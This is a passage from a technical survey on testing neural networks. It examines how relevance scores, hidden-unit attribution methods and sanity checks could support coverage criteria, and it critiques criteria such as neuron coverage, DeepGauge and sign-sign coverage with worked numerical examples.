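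The comparison may favour SAFE somewhat, because the causes of failure included poor lighting and misconfigured cameras, which change how the whole image looks. Relevance might do better on failures that look different but have the same internal cause, for example if the long-haired doctors appeared in very different settings. Still, the result counts against the assumption that internal relevance is the natural way to sort failures.

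### Choosing images to label

Labelling real photographs takes time, so engineers want to label the ones that will improve the network most. HUDD picks them by their similarity to known failures. It runs LRP on a pool of unlabelled images and assigns each one to the cluster that contains the closest failing test image. Each cluster has a quota:

quota = 0.3 × size of the test set × error rate × cluster's share of the failures

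For a traffic-sign network with 12,631 test images and an error rate of about 18%, the quotas add up to about 700 images from a pool of 9,775. Engineers label these images and add them to the training set. HUDD duplicates images from small clusters so that rare causes count as much as common ones.

Fahmy and colleagues compared this with labelling the same number of randomly chosen images, and repeated the experiment ten times.

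| Task | Images labelled | Accuracy before | After HUDD selection | After random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 1,615 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 160 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 481 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.30% |
| Facial landmarks | 502 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 704 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 258 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

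HUDD outperformed random selection every time, but by only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. For traffic signs, the improvement was 11.38 points with HUDD and 11.08 with random selection, so nearly all of the benefit came from retraining on more images.

Even this small advantage for HUDD may be overstated. HUDD chose images that resembled the network's failures on the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured accuracy on that same test set. Random selection made no use of those failures. A fairer comparison would have measured accuracy on a fresh set of images.

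An obvious alternative is to label the images that the network is least sure about. Fahmy and colleagues argue that such methods suit large image networks poorly, but they do not test them against HUDD. Their results therefore show only that relevance does slightly better than chance, which is a fairly weak baseline.

The quota's more important limitation for coverage is that it assumes the causes of failure occur in the pool in the same proportions as in the test set. If the test set contains no child seats, for example, there will be no cluster or quota for them. Fahmy and colleagues point out that the car industry's safety standard, ISO/PAS 21448, holds engineers responsible for hazardous situations missing from the test set. HUDD can draw attention to a failure only if it happened during testing, though a few occurrences among thousands of tests can be enough.

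A tester could also use relevance to alter existing images, starting with the highest-scoring parts because they contributed most to the output. This should quickly change the network's decision, but it would steer tests away from features like x₂ in the worked network, which can affect the output despite a score of zero.

### Warning of failure on the road

An engineer can't inspect heatmaps quickly enough while a self-driving car is moving, so a program has to judge them automatically. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated car. It computes a heatmap of the parts of the camera image that influenced the driving network, and treats an unusual heatmap as a sign of trouble.

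*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes how ThirdEye turns a heatmap into a single score. One option is to average the heatmap's pixels. Another is to measure the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on heatmaps from normal driving will rebuild similar ones well and strange ones badly, so a larger error indicates a stranger heatmap.

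Stocco and colleagues tested the monitor in bad weather and bad lighting, and on driving networks they had deliberately damaged. It predicted 98% of the misbehaviours, up to three seconds ahead, and did better than an existing failure predictor.

The number of false alarms matters just as much in practice. Suppose that one stretch of driving in a thousand leads to a failure, and a monitor catches 98% of these but also flags 1% of the safe stretches. It would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Speed is another difficulty, because the car has to compute heatmaps repeatedly as it drives. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* questions whether heatmaps are practical for this purpose and examines measures of the network's uncertainty instead.

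ThirdEye is closer to coverage than HUDD in one respect, because it responds to inputs that differ from earlier ones and does not need failures to learn from. But it can only assess inputs it is given, so it could show a tester that a snowy road is unfamiliar to the network only if the tester had already thought to try one.

### The gap between a score and a coverage criterion

Alshareef defines a coverage metric as a function that takes a network, a test suite and a criterion and returns a number between 0 and 1. An attribution method instead gives a score to each feature of a single input. To compute coverage from these scores, a tester has to supply several things that attribution does not provide.

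In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues point out one gap. Explanation methods assign importance to features of the input, such as a person's age or education, but the researchers want to know the importance of features inside the network. Alshareef adds in her thesis that methods which alter pixels or words can't be applied directly to these latent features.

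Both statements describe how people normally use these methods, but they are too strong as claims about what the methods can do. Hidden-unit scores are the easiest of the missing pieces to find. The others are a way to combine scores from many inputs, a finite list of things to test, and a rule for deciding when a test has covered each one.

#### Scores for hidden units

As LRP works back from the output to the input, it computes intermediate relevance scores, such as the 8 for h₁ and the 1 for h₂ in the worked network. Most users discard these scores, but HUDD depends on them.

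Removal works on hidden neurons too. Setting only h₂ to 0 lowers the output from 9 to 8, so h₂ scores 1. But removal can put the network in a state that no input could produce. Suppose the two inputs are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative. Then h₁ can be 0 only if both inputs are 0, which makes h₂ 0 as well, so no image can produce h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1. This risk is a better reason for caution than the one in the thesis.

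Latent features are harder to score than single neurons because the score of a latent feature can depend on which other features the analyst has chosen. In the worked example, the sum s = h₁ + h₂ is 5. If the analyst pairs it with the difference d = h₁ − h₂, the output is 1.5s + 0.5d, so s contributes 7.5 of the 9. If the analyst pairs it with h₁ instead, the output for the same network and input is s + h₁, so s contributes only 5. An analyst must therefore choose the whole set of latent features before scoring any of them.

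Alshareef and colleagues do fix such a set and model it with a Bayesian network, but they acknowledge that their scheme does not relate the latent features to the neural network's decisions.

#### From single inputs to a dataset

A tester needs to know which hidden units matter in general, and relevance changes from one input to the next. The obvious step is to average the scores over a dataset. The worked network shows what this can hide:

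| Input (x₁, x₂) | Relevance of h₁ | Relevance of h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 8 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 9 |
| **Mean** | **6** | **2.5** |
| **Maximum** | **8** | **9** |

h₁ is the more important neuron by the mean, but h₂ is more important by the maximum because it produces the whole output on the last input. A tester who cares about rare situations has a reason to prefer the maximum, though a single unusual input can distort it more easily than the mean.

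Because relevance scores can be negative, a neuron that supports a class on half the images and counts against it equally on the other half has an average relevance of zero. Taking absolute values avoids this but loses the sign. Each score is also specific to one output, so a neuron that is vital for recognising bicycles but useless for the other 99 classes will have a low average across all 100 classes.

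HUDD groups similar maps into clusters instead of averaging them, which is probably better when a network fails for several unrelated reasons. But it rescales each layer's scores using the lowest and highest scores among the failing images, so one extreme score can change how tight a layer's clusters appear, and therefore which layer HUDD selects.

#### A finite list of requirements

Relevance scores are continuous, but coverage requires things a tester can count. One could divide the range of each hidden unit into "low" and "high" and require the tests to reach both. For the AlexNet layer with 43,264 units, this gives 86,528 requirements, and covering every combination of low and high is infeasible.

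Attribution can shorten the list of units to test. If a tester keeps only the ten most relevant units, there are 20 separate requirements or 1,024 combinations, and a test suite could plausibly cover either. DeepImportance uses this approach in a coverage criterion based on important neurons. However, any error introduced by combining the relevance scores carries over to the list. In the table above, a tester who kept one neuron by its mean relevance would never require a test of h₂.

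HUDD's clusters also form a short, finite list, but they come from the failures that the test suite provoked. A suite that provoked fewer kinds of failure would produce fewer clusters, so using the clusters to measure how thorough the suite was would be circular.

Zohdinasab's tool DeepHyperion-CS starts from a list of features, which attribution lacks. It places test inputs on a grid whose axes are features of the input or of the system's behaviour. Each cell stands for a combination of feature values, and the empty cells show which combinations the tests have missed. People can understand these features, whereas Zohdinasab notes that developers can't easily tell from a neuron coverage report why a system failed.

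But the grid mostly describes the network from the outside, and it relies on human experts to choose the features and decide how to measure them. They may miss features that the network uses. Her later tool, DeepTheia, automatically extracts the features from what a neural network has learned about the subject, which brings the grid closer to a list of the network's internal features. Her study with human participants suggests that images in the same cell tend to resemble one another.

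#### A rule for when a requirement is met

Suppose a tester wants to cover h₁ and h₂. For the input (3, 1), the relevance of h₂ is 1 out of 9, or about 11% of the output. If the minimum relevance required for coverage is 10%, this single test achieves 100% coverage. If the minimum is 20%, coverage is 50%, and the tester needs another input such as (3, −3). LRP provides no basis for choosing between these thresholds.

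A coverage rule also has to handle wrong answers. When a network mistakes a bicycle for a motorbike, LRP normally starts from the motorbike output, so the neurons with high scores are those that supported the mistake. It would be odd to count these neurons as covered. As under the aviation standard, a test should add to coverage only after somebody has checked its result, so people still have to label the test inputs even if the relevance score is very good.

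It is also unclear how many tests each requirement needs. A line of ordinary code does the same thing each time it runs on the same values, but a neuron that responds to wheels may respond correctly to a car's wheels and incorrectly to a round window, so one successful test is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Dividing the neuron's range into smaller parts would require more tests, but somebody would have to choose the number of parts.

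ThirdEye also needs a threshold for when a heatmap is unusual enough to trigger an alarm. Its designers can choose one by comparing the alarms with the crashes that follow in the simulator. A coverage threshold has no such immediate check. To justify one, researchers would have to show that test suites with higher coverage find more of the network's faults, and that the relevance scores behind the list reflect what the network uses.

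## Scoring hidden units and checking the scores

Methods for scoring the inside of a network differ in how much computation they need and in whether they score single neurons, channels, or directions spread over a whole layer. A tester then has to combine the scores from many inputs into one ranking and check that the ranking reflects what the network uses.

### Relevance and conductance

LRP produces scores for hidden units without extra computation. With the epsilon rule in a ReLU network, each hidden score is the neuron's activation times its gradient. In the worked network, where the input (3, 1) gives h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and y = 2h₁ + h₂ = 9, the hidden scores are 4 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 1 = 1. In a convolutional network, a tester can add up the scores of all the neurons in a channel and treat the channel as the unit.

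Activation times gradient suffers from saturation, just as gradient times input does. Suppose a hidden unit computes u = 2x, and the next layer passes u on but caps it at 1. At x = 1, a small change in u has no effect, so u scores 0 even though the entire output came through it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, deal with this by extending integrated gradients to hidden units. The conductance of a unit h is the part of the integrated-gradients attribution that flows through it:

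Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives are evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the path from the baseline to the input. In the capped example, with a baseline of 0, u has a conductance of 1, which is the whole output.

Without the sum over i, the formula gives the amount of each input feature's score that passes through each hidden unit. The results for the worked network with a zero baseline are below.

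| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| x₂ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **1** | **9** |

The middle columns show the two opposing effects of x₂ that its total of 0 hides.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters (channels) in the layers they studied. They switched off high-scoring filters one at a time and compared the fall in the output with the scores. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for plain activations and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They discounted the last figure because switching off a single filter is much like taking a gradient. On average, switching off 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the network's label for an image.

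They also used the scores to select a small set of filters, which is closer to what a coverage criterion requires. They picked the filters with the highest total scores for five classes, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifier was right 69% of the time when they chose by conductance, 57% by activation times gradient and 47% by activation. With 20 filters, conductance and activation times gradient were only three points apart. Filters that distinguish the classes do well on this test, but the network itself may not rely on them.

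Their implementation was slow enough to limit the first test to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that total conductance is equivalent to a simpler path integral. The software can multiply each change in h along the path by ∂f/∂h, without computing ∂h/∂xᵢ for every input feature. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies this version to a transformer that ranks texts for a search engine.

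### Removing units and swapping activations

Ablation scores a unit by replacing its activation and measuring how far the output falls. The choice of replacement can even change the sign of the score. In the worked network, replacing the activation of h₂ with 0 gave a score of 1. The average activation of h₂ over the four inputs in the earlier table of relevance scores is 2.5, and using that as the replacement raises the output to 10.5, which gives a score of −1.5.

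Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, remove a filter by replacing its output with its average, so that later layers receive a signal of the usual size. They remove filters in combination and compute each filter's Shapley value with the same formula as for input features, treating the filters as the players. V(S), the value of a set S of filters, is the network's performance when only those filters work normally. Because V can be accuracy on a whole dataset, the scores are global from the start. They also account for interactions between filters in different layers.

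Ghorbani and Zou's main network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, which makes an exact calculation infeasible. They instead sample random orders of removal and stop each one when performance has collapsed. They also concentrate their sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On a smaller network, concentrating the sampling reduced the samples per filter from around 100,000 to under 10,000 in most cases.

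Removing the 10 filters with the highest Neuron Shapley scores cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, about twice as many had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance. But this comparison favours Neuron Shapley, because its scores are calculated by removing filters in the same way as in the test.

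The choice of V matters at least as much as the method. When Ghorbani and Zou scored filters by how much they helped an adversarial attack succeed, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy. A criterion built on the accuracy ranking could therefore miss many of the filters that matter for robustness. The testing framework in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) bases its Shapley values on changes in the model's loss and selects the neurons whose values exceed a threshold.

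Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second input. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, then repeats the first run with one unit's activation copied from the second. The change in output is the unit's score. Patching can show that two inputs have the same output for different reasons. The input (3, −3) gives y = 9, as (3, 1) does, but with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 9. Copying its h₂ into the run on (3, 1) raises the output to 17, and copying its h₁ lowers it to 1.

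Patching needs a separate run for every unit, which is expensive in a language model. A gradient approximation scores all units at once:

score ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation in the first run, a′ is its activation in the second, and the gradient is from the first run. The approximation is exact for h₁ and h₂ because y is a linear function of them. It can fail when a change switches a ReLU on or off, or when opposing routes cancel, as they do for x₂. The GradDrop correction in *AtP* addresses the cancellation.

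### Scoring a concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduce in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, scores a direction that represents a human concept. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
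3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v at right angles to its boundary represents "striped".
4. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra output rises as the activations move along v. This is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer, multiplied by v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the result is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept if its average score does not differ significantly from 0.5.

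TCAV was tested on networks trained on pictures with captions, some of them wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it depended on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps for the same task correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

TCAV measures sensitivity, but its score ignores how large that sensitivity is. In the worked network, the gradient of the output with respect to (h₁, h₂) is always (2, 1). Moving along the direction (1, 0) raises the output by 2 per unit, and moving along (0.6, −0.8) raises it by 0.4, yet both directions have a TCAV score of 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which studies adversarial attacks on TCAV, uses a version of the score that averages the sizes of the sensitivities.

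The more serious limit for coverage is that an analyst has to name each concept. A tester can use TCAV to check whether a suspected concept matters, but not to find concepts that nobody has thought of.

| Method | Unit | Scope of a score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP at a hidden layer | Neuron or channel | One input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Conductance | Neuron or channel | One input | Tens to hundreds of passes |
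| Ablation | Neuron, channel or direction | One input | 1 forward pass per unit, plus 1 |
| Neuron Shapley | Channel | A dataset | Thousands of performance measurements per unit |
| Activation patching | Neuron, channel, attention head or direction | A pair of inputs | 1 forward pass per unit, plus 2 |
| Gradient approximation to patching | Same as patching | A pair of inputs | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
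| TCAV | Direction defined by examples | A class | 1 backward pass per image, plus about 500 small classifiers |

### Combining scores over a dataset

Most of these methods score one input at a time, so the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose four neurons have the following scores for the output "motorbike" on two pictures of motorbikes and two of bicycles.

| Neuron | Motorbike 1 | Motorbike 2 | Bicycle 1 | Bicycle 2 | Mean | Mean absolute value | Share positive |
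|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| D | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 25% |

A tester who keeps the two neurons with the highest mean score (or sum, which gives the same order) will choose A and C, while one who uses the mean absolute score will choose B and D. Counting positive scores, as TCAV does, ranks C first, although C has the least influence of the four.

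Averaging within each class stops B's scores, 3 for motorbikes and −3 for bicycles, from cancelling. It doesn't help D, whose scores cancel between two pictures of the same class. Taking absolute values before averaging within each class prevents both cancellations. The order also matters within a channel, where scores of 5 and −5 at two positions add up to 0 but their absolute values add up to 10.

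How much cancels depends on the network. In a text classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, nearly all of the 256 filters kept the same sign across about 4,000 examples, so averaging signed scores across examples would lose little. But within a single example, the effects of different filters often had opposite signs and largely offset each other.

A unit that matters for only one class can also get a low overall score. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing 40 filters could make a network much worse at recognizing a class such as "carousel" while leaving overall accuracy intact. For a coverage criterion, per-class scores with absolute values are the safer default, although they produce a longer list of units.

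### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose checking relevance scores by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the heatmap at each stage. If the scores depend on what the network learned, they should change a great deal.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were random. Its output resembled that of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

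For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps of absolute values remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages. Both methods multiply by the input, so bright pixels tend to have large scores whatever the weights are.

Taking absolute values before aggregating scores prevents cancellation but also removes the sign, which responded most clearly to randomisation. Hidden-unit scores based on activation times gradient carry a similar risk. Randomising the layers above a unit leaves its activation unchanged, so a very active unit may keep a high score. A tester should therefore apply the randomisation check to the final ranking and also compare that ranking with one based on activations alone.

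A second check trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them with over 95% accuracy. Scores that explain the link between images and labels should differ between this network and the original. Gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign and still clearly showed the shape of the digit.

Later work supports the check but limits what can be concluded from a failure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passes when each picture contains two objects and only one of them determines the label. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and an edge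 detector may highlight the same pixels, so similarity alone doesn't prove that a method ignores the model.

The check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image transformer and reports low similarity after randomisation. However, a method that assigned scores at random would also pass, because its scores would change every time, so passing is only weak evidence that a method works.

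### Removing what scored highest

A more demanding check is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether performance drops. But a picture full of blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. The original network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the blanked pictures reached 63.5%.

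Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks after each removal. For every attribution method, they replaced the pixels it ranked in the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% with the average colour and trained five networks at each level. With 18 versions of the methods and three datasets, they trained 1,350 networks in total.

Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute the scores for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores and VarGrad takes their variance.

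*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR evaluates retrained models, so it is better evidence about which features are informative in the dataset than about which ones the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained models differ from the original, and that accuracy may not fall when a feature is removed if another feature carries the same information.

ROAR may also reward smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) improved its method's ROAR result by smoothing the map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommends reporting how much the scores vary between neighbouring pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes several variants of ROAR that respond to problems with replacing removed pixels with a fixed value.

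Another solution is to remove a feature while keeping the images realistic. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) uses a generative model to give every test image the same value of one feature, then runs the original classifier. In a brain scan classifier, equalising hippocampus volume cut accuracy from 82% to 53%, close to guessing, while equalising a random feature left it at 82%.

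The method was less precise on drawings of ellipses, where only the aspect ratio determined the class. Removing the aspect ratio cut accuracy from 87% to 49%, but removing the vertical position, which was unrelated to the class, cut it to 75%. Removing a random feature also cut it to 79%, so a fall in accuracy means little without a comparison.

Retraining makes even less sense for hidden units, because the retrained network's units need not correspond to the one under test. A practical alternative is to ablate units in the original network and compare the damage with that caused by ablating random units. Ghorbani and Zou did this with 20 random filters, but many of their top filters were in the early layers, so a stricter comparison would use random filters from the same layers with similar activity.

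### Comparing methods and retrained networks

When the correct scores are unknown, agreement between methods is weak evidence that their scores are right if the methods do nearly the same calculation. For example, LRP's epsilon rule and activation times gradient agree perfectly in a ReLU network, but both can be wrong about a saturated unit. Agreement between a gradient method and a removal method is more informative.

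*Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (Khakzar, 2023) finds that different methods give markedly different results and that the tests used to judge them also conflict. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on which test a researcher prefers. Sharkey and colleagues (2025), cited in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, regard validating interpretability methods with benchmarks as an open problem.

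*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) explains some of the instability. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. This is because, if two features carry almost the same information, two training runs may produce equally good models that rely on different features. A faithful ranking then has to change from one model to the other, so it isn't stable.

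Hidden neurons often overlap in the same way. Instability between training runs need not matter to a tester examining one finished network. But retraining, the usual response to a failed test, may change which units are important, so the tester would have to identify them again.

### When equal scores hide different behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

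A model with a single input shows the problem. Completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(x′). Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and three functions that start at 0:

- The first rises steadily to 2.
- The second rises to 2 at x = 1 and then stays flat.
- The third rises to 3 at x = 1.5 and then falls back to 2.

All three give x a score of 2. But a small increase in x raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

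Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. For any two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as rising and falling, a rich enough class of models contains one model of each kind with the same score for the feature. The proof fixes the behaviour near the input and changes the function elsewhere until the feature has the required score. The score alone therefore can't reliably distinguish the two kinds of behaviour, and in the worst case using it is no better than guessing.

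Feature relevance methods might work better on trained networks than on these constructions, so the paper tested them on ten trained networks for each of eight datasets. The tasks were to predict from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

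The result concerns predictions about what happens when a feature changes. It doesn't make relevance scores useless, because a score can still correctly describe how the method divided the output. But a tester who drops low-scoring units from a coverage list is predicting that varying those units won't matter much.

The risk also depends on the layer. The class output before softmax is usually a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most methods handle linear models correctly. For earlier layers, the rest of the network is non-linear, so the risk returns.

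They recommend testing the network directly by changing the feature many times and observing the output. For ten pixels, and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. Testing every unit in a network this way would take a lot of computation, but testing a sample is feasible.

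### Checks to pass before building a criterion

No single check is enough, since random scores can pass the first and correlated units can upset the others. Before using a ranking of hidden units to decide what tests must cover, a tester should do the following:

1. **Randomise the layers above the scored units and recompute the ranking.** Reject the method if the ranking stays much the same or closely follows plain activation.
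2. **Ablate the top units on inputs that played no part in the scoring.** The damage should clearly exceed that from equally active random units in the same layers, with both zero and the average as replacements.
3. **Repeat the ranking with a different kind of method and a different half of the data.** If the lists differ, keep the units on either list, because an unnecessary requirement costs a few tests while a missing one can hide a fault.
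4. **Vary a sample of the discarded units over the range of activations seen in the data.** Restore any unit that changes the network's decisions.

The last check would show that dropping h₂ for its low mean relevance is a mistake. Across the four inputs in the earlier table, h₂ ranges from 0 to 9, and moving it over this range changes the output by 9.

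## Building a criterion from neurons

The simplest way to list what to test inside a network is to list its neurons. The first coverage criteria, from 2017 onwards, measure which neurons the tests activate and how strongly. Later criteria use relevance scores to select which neurons to include.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is covered if at least one test raises its activation above a threshold, and coverage is the share of neurons that are covered.

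In the example network, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), the input (3, 1) gives activations of 4 and 1. This single test covers both neurons at a threshold of 0, for 100% coverage, but only h₁ at a threshold of 2, for 50% coverage.

Some real networks are almost as easy to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) reports 100% neuron coverage with two inputs on LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Most inputs activate all of its neurons. Many inputs that exposed suspect behaviour turned up only after coverage reached 100%, so full neuron coverage is a poor signal to stop testing.

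Sekhon proposes a stricter criterion based on groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. For each pair within a group, the tests must produce every combination of on and off. LeNet-5, a larger digit classifier, has 651,720 such groups. Across three LeNet networks, ten random inputs averaged 8.9% on this criterion and 30.5% on neuron coverage.

On LeNet-1, 550 inputs still reached only about 11.6%, because neurons that are nearly always on rarely produce the combinations that include "off". A low percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether the test suite is weak or no realistic input could meet the requirements.

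### Ranges, extremes and rankings

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, look at how strongly each neuron responds. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They then define several criteria:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage counts the neurons that the tests push below their lowest recorded value, plus those they push above their highest. There are two requirements per neuron.
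- Strong activation coverage counts only the values above the highest.
- Top-k coverage counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

If the four inputs in the earlier relevance table are the training data for the worked network, h₁ ranges from 0 to 4 and h₂ from 0 to 9. The new test (6, 1) gives activations of 7 and 4, with the following results.

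| Criterion | Requirements | Met by (6, 1) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 2 neurons | 2 | 100% |
| k-multisection, k = 3 | 6 sections | 1 | 17% |
| Boundary | 4 extremes | 1 | 25% |
| Strong activation | 2 upper extremes | 1 | 50% |
| Top-1 | 2 neurons | 1 | 50% |

Boundary coverage can never exceed 50% here, because both neurons already reach 0 in training and a ReLU cannot go lower.

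Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then added 10,000 adversarial versions of them. On LeNet-4, adding the images from one attack raised k-multisection coverage (with k = 10,000) from 39.7% to 52.3%, and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They take such increases as a sign that higher coverage is associated with a better chance of finding defects.

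But the enlarged suite had twice as many tests, and adding tests cannot lower coverage. If each test's activation were equally likely to fall in any of 10,000 sections, 10,000 tests would reach about 63% of them and 20,000 would reach about 86%. Adding 10,000 ordinary images instead would have shown how much of the increase came from size alone.

Suite size is less likely to explain the rise in strong activation coverage, since ordinary images seldom push neurons beyond their training range. However, adding 10,000 images from another attack, Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, left strong activation coverage unchanged at 13.5%.

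Ma and colleagues also count distinct patterns, where a pattern is the set of the most active neurons from every layer. On LeNet-1, the 10,000 test images produced only 76 patterns when they counted one neuron per layer. On ResNet-50, a much larger network, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns, so counting patterns in a network of that size is little different from counting tests.

Testers also use these criteria as targets for generating new tests. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the targets conflict. A test that pushes a neuron outside its training range cannot also reach a section within that range. They therefore treat k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage as separate goals in one search.

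### Pairs of neurons and surprising inputs

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires each condition to change a decision independently. In their sign-sign coverage, the conditions are the neurons of one layer and the decisions are the neurons of the next. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons if three things are true:

1. The neuron in the earlier layer switches on or off between the two inputs.
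2. No other neuron in that layer switches.
3. The neuron in the later layer switches.

Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because a neuron that switches sign between two inputs must be on for one of them.

Their own example shows a weakness. In the small network from the background section, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair of neurons that come first in each hidden layer. The activations in the first hidden layer are (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), respectively. The first neuron switches off, while the second counts as on both times because Sun and colleagues treat a sum of exactly 0 as on. In the next layer, the first neuron's sum falls from 0.8 to −14, so it switches off too.

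But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, which rose from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. Switching off the first neuron alone would have left the sum at 0, which still counts as on. Sign-sign coverage keeps the other neurons from switching but lets their values change, so it does not show the independent effect that MC/DC requires.

Sun and colleagues also define three variants in which a large change in value replaces one or both of the switches. They tested all four criteria on ten digit classifiers, using a solver to find the smallest change to an image that would cover each pair. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs revealed an adversarial example. Some of these errors may be due to the solver, since adversarial attacks also look for small changes.

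To reduce the number of pairs, they tried keeping only the ten largest incoming weights for each neuron. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed about the same. This is a crude way of testing only the important connections without using relevance scores.

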